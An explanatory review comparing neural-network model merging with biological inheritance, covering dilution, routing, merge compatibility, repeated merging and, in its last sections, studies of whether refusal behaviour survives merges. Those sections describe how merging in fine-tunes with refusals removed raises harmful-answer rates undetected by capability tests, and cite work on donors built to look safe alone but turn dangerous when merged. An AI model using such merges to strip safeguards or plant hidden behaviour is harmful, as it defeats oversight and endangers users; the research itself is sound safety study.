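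Zaman and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why averaging improves models. Models trained for the same purpose share the skills they need but make different mistakes, so an average keeps the skills and loses many of the mistakes. Zaman and colleagues also used averaging to remove unwanted traits, and reduced measures of social bias by up to 68 per cent. But a single merge may also remove a rare skill that a developer wants to keep.

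### Why the number of parents can cancel out

A rare trait does not always do worse when a merge has more parents. Gilestro proves this for a child model that learns from samples of its parents' outputs. In the proof, an "item" is a skill or fact that appears in those outputs with some frequency. Each of N parents independently has a rare item with probability q, and each sample from a parent that has it contains the item with probability p. The child learns from n samples, drawn either from one parent chosen at random or from an equal mixture of all N.

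The proposition is that the item's expected frequency in the child's samples is q × p either way. If the item is so rare that n × p is far below 1, its chance of appearing at least once is also nearly the same.

Suppose one model in a hundred has an item, the item appears in one of every 10,000 of that model's outputs, and the child learns from 200 samples. A single random parent has a 1 per cent chance of having the item, and if it does, there is about a 2 per cent chance that the 200 samples include it. The child's chance of seeing the item is therefore about 1 in 5,000. With ten parents, the chance that at least one has the item is nearly ten times higher, but its frequency in the mixture is ten times lower, so the child's chance of seeing it is still about 1 in 5,000.

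The result depends on the item being rare and on the comparison being with a parent chosen at random. If the child would usually see several copies from a parent that has the item, mixing the parents is safer than relying on one, which might lack it. A developer who knows which model has the skill can train on that model alone. Compared with that, adding nine parents without the skill cuts the child's chance of learning it to a tenth.

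Gilestro contrasts mixing with a "union", which gives every item the frequency it has in the parent where it is most common. With a union, each additional parent improves the chance of keeping a rare item, but the developer needs a way to check which parent to trust.

The proof covers averaged outputs, and Gilestro notes that it applies to averaged weights only by analogy, because of the nonlinearity described above. Averaging N models reduces a weight change found in only one of them to exactly 1/N of its size, but this doesn't determine how often the merged model will show the behaviour.

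### Averaging compared with routing

Gilestro also compared averaging with routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. The specialists were the three puzzle and arithmetic adapters described earlier, each trained on one family of tasks. A program marked their answers right or wrong.

On the easier tasks with the smallest base, the merge led by 0.65 to 0.59, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The lead was statistically clear for a TIES merge (p = 0.006) but less certain for a plain average (p = 0.09), which was ahead in four of the five runs. With SmolLM2, an unrelated base of 1.7 billion weights, merging was ahead in all five runs, by 0.66 to 0.61 on average.

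These gains illustrate the Fisher–Muller effect, since merging combined skills that had developed in separate models. Without recombination, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can end up together only if one arises again in the other's lineage. Sexual reproduction can combine them directly, so a sexual population can adapt faster.

This success is compatible with dilution. A merge can lose part of every skill and still score higher overall, because the overall score covers all three families and a specialist in list puzzles has no training in the other two. The merge's lead is larger on the family each model handled worst, where the SmolLM2 merge scored 0.32 and the best specialist scored 0.13.

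Dilution did more harm on the harder tasks. Over three runs with a base of seven billion weights, the plain average and the best specialist both scored 0.41, while routing scored 0.50 and beat averaging in every run. On SmolLM2, averaging scored 0.17, below the best specialist, and routing scored 0.33. But on the easier tasks at seven billion weights, averaging did as well as routing. The base could already do much of what those tasks required, so there was little specialist skill to lose.

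Gilestro concludes that routing's lead over averaging depends on "headroom", meaning how far the average falls short of what the specialists could score together. This is nearly true by definition, since a router that always picks the right specialist gets that joint score. It is still a useful reason to test the average against the specialists before relying on it. Routing can score higher, but the developer must keep every specialist and work out which one should answer each question.

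### Whether TIES and DARE make inheritance particulate

TIES can pass on individual weights undiluted. In the two-weight example, it gave each weight the value from one of the parents. Its averaging step ignores zeros, so it does not divide by N when only one parent changed a weight. Yuan and colleagues blame dilution for the weaker results of both TIES and task arithmetic, but that explanation fits plain averaging better. However, TIES can trim away a small change, or shrink it if the developer sets a coefficient below 1.

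DARE can imitate Mendelian inheritance even more closely when a developer merges two fine-tunes with a drop rate of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.5 for each. DARE doubles every change that survives the random dropping, and the coefficient then halves it, which restores its original size. Each of B's changes therefore has a one-half chance of passing on whole and is otherwise lost. Unlike Mendelian inheritance, DARE draws separately for each parent, so a merge may get both parents' changes to a weight, or neither.

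But this doesn't make behaviour particulate, because a behaviour usually depends on many weights. If one depends on 10,000 changed weights, this version of DARE will pass on between 4,900 and 5,100 of the changes in about 95 per cent of merges. Nearly every merge therefore gets about half of those changes, much as with averaging. Human height is similar. Parents pass on each gene whole, but so many genes affect height that children tend to fall between their parents.

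A merging method can also treat larger groups of weights as units. Yuan and colleagues designed one that keeps each model's unshared changes at full size and averages only the shared ones. Its mean score across twelve tests was 64.8, compared with 58.3 for task arithmetic, 60.0 for TIES and 63.3 for the better of two DARE versions. Enlarging the unshared changes by 11 to 20 per cent, to make up for losses in the shared ones, raised the mean score to 66.6. Keeping unshared changes at full size therefore helped, but it covered only part of each skill. The method still averaged about 94 per cent of the coding model's changes, because another model had changed the same weights.

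*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) swaps whole layers, or modules within them, between models. Tests in Bengali compared strict swapping with a version that partly blended modules when neither model's was clearly more specialised. The blended version did better in nine of twelve comparisons, usually by less than a point, so passing on larger pieces whole is not always an improvement.

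A bacterial gene is a more self-contained unit. A resistance gene may encode an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic, and a cell that acquires and can express the gene makes that enzyme. When the cell divides, each daughter normally gets a complete copy, so the gene is as effective after thirty divisions as after one. Jenkin agreed that this kind of inheritance would let a new feature take over a species.

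Merging by weight arithmetic is therefore a weaker way to spread a trait than horizontal gene transfer. It can bring a trait into another lineage, but the trait tends to fade if developers keep merging the result equally with models that lack it. To prevent this, they have to give the donor a large coefficient, train the skill again, or test the merges and keep those that still have it. An adapter avoids the problem as long as people copy it whole and leave it separate from the base. Unlike Jenkin's animals, the donor model remains available after the merge. If a trait has faded in later models, anyone with the donor's file can merge it in again at full strength.

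## When parents are incompatible and when repeated merging fails

Transfer can fail even when the donor is suitable. Bacteria destroy or lose much of the foreign DNA that reaches them, and merging some pairs of neural networks produces a model that is worse than either parent.

### Barriers to gene transfer

Many bacteria attack foreign DNA as soon as it enters the cell. Their restriction enzymes cut DNA at a particular short sequence, while a chemical mark protects the cell's own copies of that sequence. CRISPR systems store short pieces of DNA from earlier invaders, mostly viruses and plasmids, and use them to find and cut matching DNA.

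DNA that survives may still fail to join the chromosome, because the rate of exchange falls roughly exponentially as the two sequences diverge. *E. coli* and *Salmonella* differ in 15 to 20 per cent of their DNA and rarely exchange genes in this way. This is partly because mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors, also interrupts exchanges between badly matched strands. When researchers disabled it, exchange between the two species became up to a thousand times more frequent.

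A gene that does join the chromosome must also work there. In 1999, Ravi Jain, Maria Rivera and James Lake proposed the complexity hypothesis, which holds that genes transfer less successfully if their products interact with many others. They wanted to explain why "informational" genes, which copy DNA and translate it into proteins, seemed to move between lineages less often than "operational" genes, such as those for metabolism. A bacterial ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, has more than fifty proteins that must fit together. *Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene* explains that a new host is less likely to have the partners such a protein needs, in the right configuration. An enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic needs far fewer partners.

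Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer*, tested the idea with data left over from genome sequencing. Laboratories had sequenced 74 species by cutting up each one's DNA and putting random fragments into *E. coli* on plasmids. Genes that harm *E. coli* should turn up less often among these fragments. Burch and colleagues compared 1,295 genes, correcting for gene length and position. Genes with more interaction partners transferred less well, and so did genes that differed more from *E. coli*'s own version. This difference reduced transfer more for genes with many partners.

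The last result favours the complexity hypothesis over the balance hypothesis, under which transferred genes do harm because they produce the wrong quantity of protein. If quantity were the only problem, a nearly identical gene would do as much harm as a distantly related one. But the effect of having many partners was small, and earlier experiments had not detected it. The method also shows only whether *E. coli* tolerates a gene on a plasmid, not how often that gene would arrive in nature.

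Comparisons of natural genomes mostly agree. Wellner, Lurie and Gophna (2007), in *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer*, found that transferred genes take part in fewer protein interactions than other genes. But genes with many partners can still transfer. *Horizontal Gene Transfers in prokaryotes show differential preferences for metabolic and translational genes* reports that genes for translation moved between bacteria more often than metabolic genes did, but rarely moved between bacteria and archaea, which are much more distant relatives. This fits the finding that partners matter most when the two versions of a gene are very different.

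### Which networks can be averaged

MergeKit can combine any models whose blocks of weights match in shape. The shapes must match because merging pairs each weight with a counterpart, so the parents normally need the same architecture. Model files have no equivalent of the restriction enzymes that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA, so the developer finds out whether the result works only after merging.

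Parents with matching shapes can still be incompatible, because two networks can do the same thing with different arrangements of weights. In the common ReLU design, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two such units with incoming weights of 1 and −1, and its output is the sum of theirs. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so the network computes the absolute value of x. A second network with incoming weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function with its units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

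This freedom to renumber units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, all equivalent. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starts will almost certainly end up with different arrangements. Software can partly correct this by renumbering and rescaling one network's units to match the other's before averaging, a step called alignment. Fine-tunes of the same base model rarely need alignment because they inherit the same numbering.

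Researchers judge whether two networks can be averaged by following the straight line between their weights. If the error stays low all the way along, the networks have linear mode connectivity. If it rises, the size of the rise is the barrier:

barrier = the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of error((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t) × error(A) + t × error(B)]

Here A and B are the two sets of weights, and t is B's share. A curved path of low error often connects two good networks, but this doesn't help with merging, because an average of their weights lies on the straight line between them.

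### Whether distance or conflict causes the barrier

Two networks might merge badly because they have drifted far apart or learned incompatible things. Gilestro tried to separate these explanations by measuring the barrier between small image classifiers before and after alignment. For networks trained on the same task from different random starts, alignment reduced the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001, so nearly all of it had come from how their neurons were numbered and scaled.

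Other pairs learned conflicting labels, so the two networks assigned some of the same images to different classes. Alignment hardly changed their barrier, which went from 0.502 to 0.497, and the merged network was useless. As Gilestro raised the share of classes in conflict, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. The alignment software may not find the best match, so a better program might remove more of the barrier. It could not remove all of it, because a network that gives one answer per image must differ from at least one parent wherever the parents' answers differ.

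Gilestro then tested whether distance alone, without conflict, makes networks incompatible. Each network in a pair trained on classes that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. After alignment, no barrier remained at any point. Each specialist alone scored about 0.50 because it had forgotten the other's classes, while the network made by averaging their weights scored 0.955.

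Language models behaved similarly. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for an ambiguous instruction, such as to sort a list with no direction given. At full conflict, each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on these questions, while the merges scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs. A merge that had adopted one parent's convention would have done about as well as that parent, so these merges had lost some of both conventions. When the specialists learned unrelated tasks instead, training them for twelve passes through the data rather than one raised the merge's score from 0.76 to 0.95.

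Gilestro compares the failed merges to reproductive isolation, in which two populations can no longer produce healthy offspring together. Biologists often trace this to Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities, genetic changes that are harmless in the population where they arose but harmful in combination. The comparison is incomplete because Gilestro had to train the networks to disagree, and isolation never emerged from changes that were harmless on their own. The experiments show that conflict can make two lineages incompatible, but not how often lineages develop such conflicts by themselves. Such conflicts seem likely to arise sometimes, since independent developers often choose different answer formats for similar questions.

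Distance did do harm in the bacterial experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that some of the donors separated from *E. coli* billions of years ago, whereas most of Gilestro's networks had recently shared a base. Every weight in a neural network works together with many others, so under the complexity hypothesis merging should be very difficult. It may succeed largely because fine-tunes differ so little. Gilestro also cites two studies in which longer training harmed merging by plain averaging, so distance may matter under other conditions.

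### Predicting a failed merge

If conflict between parents makes merges fail, a developer should be able to detect it before merging. Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialist language models, three for each of 13 training conditions. Some parents learned contradictory answers to the same questions, some learned matching answers from shared data, and some trained for longer on unrelated tasks. Gilestro then measured the merge penalty, which is the accuracy a merged model loses compared with giving each task to the parent trained on it.

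The most direct test was to give both parents the same questions and count how often their answers differed. The disagreement rate had a moderate rank correlation of 0.45 with the merge penalty, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.40 when Gilestro predicted each condition from the others. Counting only disagreements in which both parents were confident gave a correlation of 0.46, although Gilestro had expected a clearer improvement.

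Gilestro's results give good reason to distrust the cosine between the parents' weight changes, one version of model kinship, as a warning sign of a bad merge. Cosine at first seemed a better predictor because its correlation with the penalty was 0.60 in an initial set of pairs that varied only conflict and training time, so more similar changes went with worse merges. But the conflicting parents had also trained on the same prompts, which makes weight changes more alike. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflicting, the correlation fell to 0.03. With only 39 pairs, however, the differences between individual predictors were not statistically significant.

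Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, also found cosine uninformative. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images and text, separately on six image tasks. Their method calculates how adding a little of model B's task vector would change model A's outputs. At a merge coefficient of 0.4, this forecast had a correlation of 0.75 with the drop in accuracy across 30 ordered pairs, compared with 0.12 for cosine.

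The two-weight example shows how the forecast works. Suppose a model's output is the product of its weights. Fine-tune A, at (1.4, 2.0), outputs 2.8. B's task vector is (−0.1, 0.6), and the forecast rate of change at A is

2.0 × (−0.1) + 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.64

With a coefficient of 0.2, the forecast rise is 0.128 and the true rise is 0.126. With a coefficient of 1, the forecast rise is 0.64 and the true rise is 0.58. Calculating the rate at the base (1.0, 2.0) instead gives 0.4, which is wrong even for a small merge.

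Hidekel and Raviv saw the same pattern in real models. The forecast worked well close to model A and badly when they calculated it at the base. For a complete merge of all six tasks, a single calculation was off by 3.5 to 11.8 accuracy points, depending on the merging method. Adding a second calculation partway to the merge reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points. Both this forecast and Gilestro's questions depend on how the parents behave, whereas cosine similarity depends only on their weights.

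In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) found that similar weight changes do predict success. They merged pairs drawn from 70 CLIP models and plotted the results for 2,409 pairs, comparing each merge with the better of its parents on ordinary photographs and on five sets of unusual ones. Many merges did worse on both, and the researchers report that those that improved on both combined well-aligned weight changes.

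The main difference is that all 70 models had been fine-tuned on the same task, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They differed only in training settings, so no two parents had learned conflicting labels and none had a separate skill to contribute. What two updates shared was therefore probably useful for the task, and much of the rest may have been noise. Gilestro's specialists often had different tasks, so two updates could be dissimilar simply because each contained something the other lacked.

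The merging method matters too. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, which averages two updates and then multiplies the result by

2 × cosine / (1 + cosine)

The multiplier is 0.95 for a cosine of 0.9 but only 0.18 for a cosine of 0.1, so merging a badly aligned pair gives a model close to the original, with most of the ImageNet training removed. This rule accounts for some of the link between alignment and success. The layer-by-layer similarities shown also come from just one successful and one unsuccessful pair. However, there is some separate evidence for the link, because choosing models for an ordinary average by their similarity worked about as well as choosing them by their scores on test images.

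Similarity may therefore help a developer choose among several models trained for the same task. For models with different purposes, giving the parent models the same questions is a better test of compatibility.

### Merging public fine-tunes at random

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged fine-tunes that other people had published, whereas controlled experiments use parents that the researchers trained for the purpose. They used four base models with three to eight billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, and collected 12 fine-tunes of each from Hugging Face. They drew 15 random groups of each size (two, four, six, eight and ten models), merged each group by several methods, and also merged all 12. They tested every merged model on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and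 reasoning.

The fine-tunes had little in common. Those of the smaller Llama model included models for automating homes, giving feedback on student work and valuing offers on a television show. One had been trained for safety, and another altered to stop it refusing requests. Only a quarter of all the fine-tunes beat their base model on the 16 tests, and the average fine-tune scored 1.11 points below its base.

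The study covered six basic techniques. Besides task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock, it included three that divide an update into separate directions of change, some stronger than others:

- TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each fine-tune and makes them as independent of one another as possible.
- Iso-C gives all directions in the combined update the same strength.
- Subspace Boosting strengthens the weakest directions, and can be added to either task arithmetic or TIES.

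The table shows the average change in score compared with the base, in percentage points.

| Method | Two models | Twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

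Task arithmetic was the most reliable way to gain more than a fraction of a point. Every task arithmetic merge of six or more models beat its base. Subspace Boosting gave a similar result with twelve models but seriously harmed performance with two. TSV-Merge and Iso-C harmed performance more as the groups grew, and none of their twelve-model merges beat the base.

Hitit and colleagues also report that, for three of the four bases, task arithmetic usually beat the best single fine-tune. This claim is less secure because, for every base, their results table shows some individual fine-tunes scoring higher than the one labelled best. For the smaller Qwen model, nine of the twelve do. The comparison with the base does not have this problem.

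Task arithmetic succeeded here because it averaged the task vectors. Hitit and colleagues used MergeKit's default setting, which divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√12, or 0.29, times as long as each of them, so the merge stayed close to the base model. When the researchers turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the coefficient.

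TIES has no such protection, because it discards the small changes and opposing signs that would otherwise help cancel the updates out. Its accuracy fell as the coefficient rose, so the researchers set the coefficient to 0.1, which largely explains why its merges differed so little from the base. Iso-C and TSV-Merge moved the weights much further, often by a distance of 100 to 300, while the other methods usually stayed below 50. Hitit and colleagues think these two methods pushed the merges out of the low-error region around the base.

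For comparison, Hitit and colleagues chose three mathematical and three medical fine-tunes for each Qwen model. Merging all six usually worked about as well on each subject as merging only that subject's three. This agrees with Gilestro's finding that separate skills need not interfere. It does not establish that conflicting answers caused the trouble in the random groups, because the researchers did not measure how often the parents disagreed, and some of the random fine-tunes may have been poor.

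### Stagnation as models grow alike

A merged model has the same architecture as its parents, so a developer can merge it again. Hu and colleagues, whose measure of model kinship appeared earlier, tested repeated merging. They started with the same three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, the best of which averaged 66.28 on three tests. In each generation, they merged every pair of the three best models so far.

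The best score reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped improving. By the fourth generation, the kinship between the parent models was between 0.94 and 0.98, so they had few differences left to combine. Hu and colleagues compare this to inbreeding, but blending inheritance is a better comparison because, as Fisher pointed out, it steadily removes the variation that selection needs. Inbreeding in animals often produces unhealthy offspring, because it brings together two copies of the same harmful variant, whereas these merges were about as good as their parents.

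To restore some variety, the researchers changed the procedure so that each generation also merged the best model with the one least like it. This raised the best score to 69.06 in the third generation and 69.13 in the fifth. The final score was 0.41 points higher than with the simpler procedure, and the gain in a similar experiment with Llama 2 was 0.2 points, but differences this small could be due to chance.

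Merges made by hobbyists show a similar slowdown. Hu and colleagues traced the family tree of YamshadowExperiment28-7B, which ranked among the best merged models of its size on a public leaderboard. One of its lines of descent began with a merge of two models with a kinship of 0.02, which scored 2.89 points above its parents' average. Later merges on that line had kinships as high as 0.98, and most gained well under half a point.

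Across a wider sample of public merges, kinship correlated negatively with the gain from merging (−0.50), though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Its correlation with the size of the change, whether up or down, was −0.59 (p = 0.023). Merging dissimilar parents therefore tends to produce larger gains or losses, which makes the result harder to predict. One merge in the sample scored 5.96 points below its parents' average.

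### Six generations of merging

Hu and colleagues trained no new skills between merges, whereas Gilestro's three lineages, described earlier, learned a new skill in each of six generations. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, from public datasets for tasks such as science questions and reading comprehension. Each lineage stored its skills in an adapter on a base model with 1.5 billion weights, and training on new skills also included examples of older ones. The lineages followed different merging rules, with three training runs for each rule.

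| Rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge for two generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that could refuse a merge had an early lead over those that never merged, by 0.68 to 0.60, because a partner could supply skills they had not yet learned. The lead disappeared as every lineage learned the full set. Lineages forced to merge with another lineage kept pace for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Their accuracy fell to 0.24 even on the skills they had been taught directly.

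Gilestro tested several explanations for the collapse. One was the practice material, but lineages that practised on examples they had generated themselves collapsed in much the same way, to 0.31. Another was a conflict between two of the datasets, which used different answers for a two-way choice, "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. Gilestro therefore ran two more versions of the experiment, one with this pair in the first two generations of every lineage and one with it in the last two. Lineages that had to merge collapsed in both versions, ending at 0.28 and 0.39, while lineages that never merged reached 0.80 and 0.78.

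In the version with the late conflict, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the conflicting pair of conventions arrived, so that pair can't have started it. This makes the conflict explanation weaker here than in the experiments on single merges. Gilestro still thinks that conflicting conventions determine how much damage each merge does, and that something else determines when the collapse begins.

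Gilestro also found little evidence that merging fails because a partner has nothing new to add. Among lineages that could refuse, refusals rose from 44 per cent of proposed merges in the first generation to 100 per cent in the sixth, while the number of skills a partner could add fell. In another version, all lineages began with the same skill, so partners had nothing to add at the start, most in the third generation and nothing again at the end. Refusals still rose steadily. Once Gilestro accounted for the generation, refusals had almost no correlation with what the partner could add (−0.07).

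Choosing merges carefully didn't help the lineages either, since a fixed rule to stop after the second generation did equally well. The remaining explanations are that adapters in later generations had been trained for longer and that they held more skills. Training time and the number of skills increased together in every version of the experiment, so it can't separate their effects.

Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66 and beat merging with another lineage in every run. The ancestor lacked its descendant's three latest skills but had learned everything else in the same way. Gilestro compares this to a seed bank, from which a plant population can breed with its own past. The comparison between the two kinds of partner may be slightly uneven, because a lineage has no trained ancestor that old until its fourth generation and so may have merged fewer times.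 The ancestor has nothing new to contribute, and averaging with it dilutes recent learning, which may be why the result was still well below 0.80.

An ancestor is a close relative, and Hu and colleagues' models stopped improving when they merged with close relatives. The two results are compatible because the models had different sources of new skills. Hu and colleagues' models could improve only by merging, so they needed partners that differed from them. Gilestro's lineages kept learning from data, and the main risk was that a merge would damage skills they already had. An ancestor is a safer partner in that case. Developers also use aligned ancestors to restore safety behaviour that later training has weakened.

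## Whether safety behaviour survives a merge with a capability-focused model

When a developer merges a chat model with a medical one, perhaps only the chat model refuses harmful requests, and merging can weaken that trait like any other the parents don't share. In several studies that tested this, some merges kept nearly all of the aligned parent's safety behaviour, while others were less safe than either parent.

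### What the tests measure

Most studies measure refusal by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and having another model, the judge, decide whether each answer is safe. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests the model complies with. A few studies measure harm recognition (whether a model can tell how harmful a request is) or toxicity, such as hateful or abusive text.

These tests cover only a small part of what people mean by a model's values. A model that refuses every request on the list might still deceive its users, flatter them or cause damage while doing a permitted task. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Skills Meet Safety* that a badly damaged merge may have a low harmful-response rate because it refuses everything, so a safety score means little unless researchers also test what the model can do. Song and Zheng add that researchers should check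 whether alignment is consistent across levels of capability, which a single average can't show.

### The first study

To their knowledge, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues were the first to evaluate the alignment of merged models, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024). They gave the models 1,733 unsafe requests from a public dataset and used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. Their alignment score is the percentage of answers judged safe.

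The experiments began with two pairs of parent models. The first paired Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a specialist in science and mathematics. The second paired Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist. In both pairs, the specialist did better on its subject but was much less safe.

Hammoud and colleagues chose the merge coefficients and other settings in three ways:

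- Grid search: try many settings and keep the merge with the best accuracy on the subject.
- Evolutionary search on subject data: vary the settings over many rounds and keep those with which the merge best reproduces expert answers to subject questions.
- Evolutionary search on subject and safety data: run the same search, but also score how well the merge reproduces refusals of harmful questions.

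The table gives their results for TIES. The accuracy columns show the average score on science tests for the first pair and biology tests for the second.

| Model | Mistral pair: safe answers (%) | Mistral pair: accuracy (%) | Llama pair: safe answers (%) | Llama pair: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
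| Merge, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, subject data only | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Merge, subject and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

The Mistral merge tuned on subject data alone was less safe than either parent. Adding safety data to the search raised its safety score by 16.5 points and the Llama merge's by 16.2. Neither merge was less accurate than its counterpart tuned on subject data alone.

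The parents and the merging method were the same in both searches, so the difference came from what each search scored. A search that scores only subject knowledge does not favour settings that preserve refusal. Similarly, bacteria often lose a resistance plasmid once the antibiotic is gone, because the plasmid uses resources and no longer helps them survive. Developers who choose merges by their scores on capability tests are running the same kind of search, even if they do it by hand, so their choice of tests strongly affects which behaviours survive.

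The size of the effect is less certain. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced their machine-written biology questions with real ones, the search on subject data alone produced a Llama merge with a safety score of 89.7, up from 79.8. Adding real safety data raised the score to 96.2, a gain of only 6.5 points, so much of the original loss came from poor subject data. With SLERP, the search on machine-written subject data even produced a safer Llama merge than grid search, scoring 86.0 against 82.3. Llama Guard 2 also both selected the example refusals and judged the merges, so the search may have favoured merges whose responses it rates as safe.

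Merging three models made the problem worse. Hammoud and colleagues added WizardMath, a mathematics model with a safety score of 80.0, to the Mistral pair. When the searches used only subject data, the TIES merge scored 49.1 and the merge using DARE with TIES scored 48.3. The least safe parent scored 65.0 in that experiment, so a merge can be much less safe than all of its parents. Adding safety data to the searches raised these scores to 76.6 and 81.1, still well below Mistral's 91.6.

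The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits these three-parent merges better than the Llama pair. In that pair, OpenBioLLM gave harmful answers to more than half of the unsafe requests, but the merge found by grid search kept most of Llama's safety score.

### Mathematics donors and donors that do not refuse

Ma and colleagues ran a more systematic test of 120 merges. They combined three aligned recipients with two kinds of donor, using four merging methods and five merge coefficients from 0.2 to 1. One donor was an adapter trained on mathematics, and the other was a public fine-tune that no longer refuses harmful requests. In every merge, they calculated the donor's task vector using the recipient as the base.

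Each merge was tested on 400 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for merges made by task arithmetic.

| Recipient | Before merging | Mathematics, 0.2 | Mathematics, 1 | No refusals, 0.2 | No refusals, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 26.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 53.0 |
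| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.2 | 50.7 | 65.2 |

The donor without refusals made all three recipients less safe. The mathematics donor raised the compliance rate only on Mistral, which had complied with nearly half of the requests before merging. At a coefficient of 1, the two donors reduced Mistral's safety equally. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned model can tolerate a harmless donor, whereas almost any merge makes a weakly aligned one less safe. This is plausible, but Mistral was the only weakly aligned model in the experiment, so something else about it could be the cause.

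The mathematics donor did no measurable harm to the safety of Qwen or Llama. It also appeared to improve their safety, but this finding is less reliable. The researchers examined the answers and found that the improvement was largely a scoring artefact. Most of the artefact involved requests for copyrighted text, where the judges had marked answers as harmful that an official check for word-for-word copying cleared.

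The four methods gave rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other in every comparison, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that the donor matters and the method doesn't. But the methods differ little when there is only one donor. A weighted average of the recipient and donor is the same calculation as task arithmetic, and TIES has no opposing signs to resolve. Other studies found larger differences between methods when a merge combined two separate fine-tunes.

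The results also show that a capability test may give little warning that a merge has made a model less safe. Merging Qwen with the donor without refusals at a coefficient of 0.6 left its score on a school mathematics test at about 80 per cent and its MMLU score at about 74 per cent, but raised its harmful-response rate from 19.5 to 46.0 per cent.

### Overlap with the directions that carry refusal

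Ma and colleagues attribute the difference between donors to the directions of their task vectors. They compared each aligned model's weights with those of a version that doesn't refuse, and treated the strongest directions in the difference as those that carry refusal. They define a donor's overlap with these directions as the share of its task vector's squared length that lies along them.

In the two-weight example, suppose that fine-tune A is the aligned model and that its safety training changed only the first weight. Medical fine-tune B has the task vector (−0.1, 0.6), so its overlap with the safety direction is

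(−0.1)² / ((−0.1)² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.03

Nearly all of B's change is on the other weight, so adding it should hardly affect refusal.

The overlap was about 0.001 for the mathematics donors and 0.99 for the donors without refusals. The second figure is high partly because the researchers had used the same kind of change to find the refusal directions. A coding adapter that was not used to find these directions provided a better test. Its overlap was also about 0.001, and merging it into Qwen left the harmful-response rate near its original level, at 24 per cent. Adapters for medicine, finance and law had equally low overlaps.

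But low overlap doesn't guarantee a safe merge. Another public fine-tune without refusals had an overlap of only 0.001, yet merging it into Qwen raised the rate from 20 to 47 per cent. A fine-tune on ordinary instructions, with an overlap of 0.034, raised it to 28 per cent. Among six public models whose makers had tried to remove refusals, overlap was a poor predictor of how often each one complied with harmful requests. High overlap is therefore a useful warning, but a donor with low overlap can still damage refusal through other weights.

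Ma and colleagues also found that a merged model's results on a fixed set of harmful requests did not predict how well it resisted adversarial prompts. They cite research showing that someone can build donor models that look safe alone and become dangerous only when merged.

### Refusal without recognition

A merge can keep one kind of safety behaviour and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, and another to refuse adversarial harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal shares by four methods.

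| Model | Correct harm level (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

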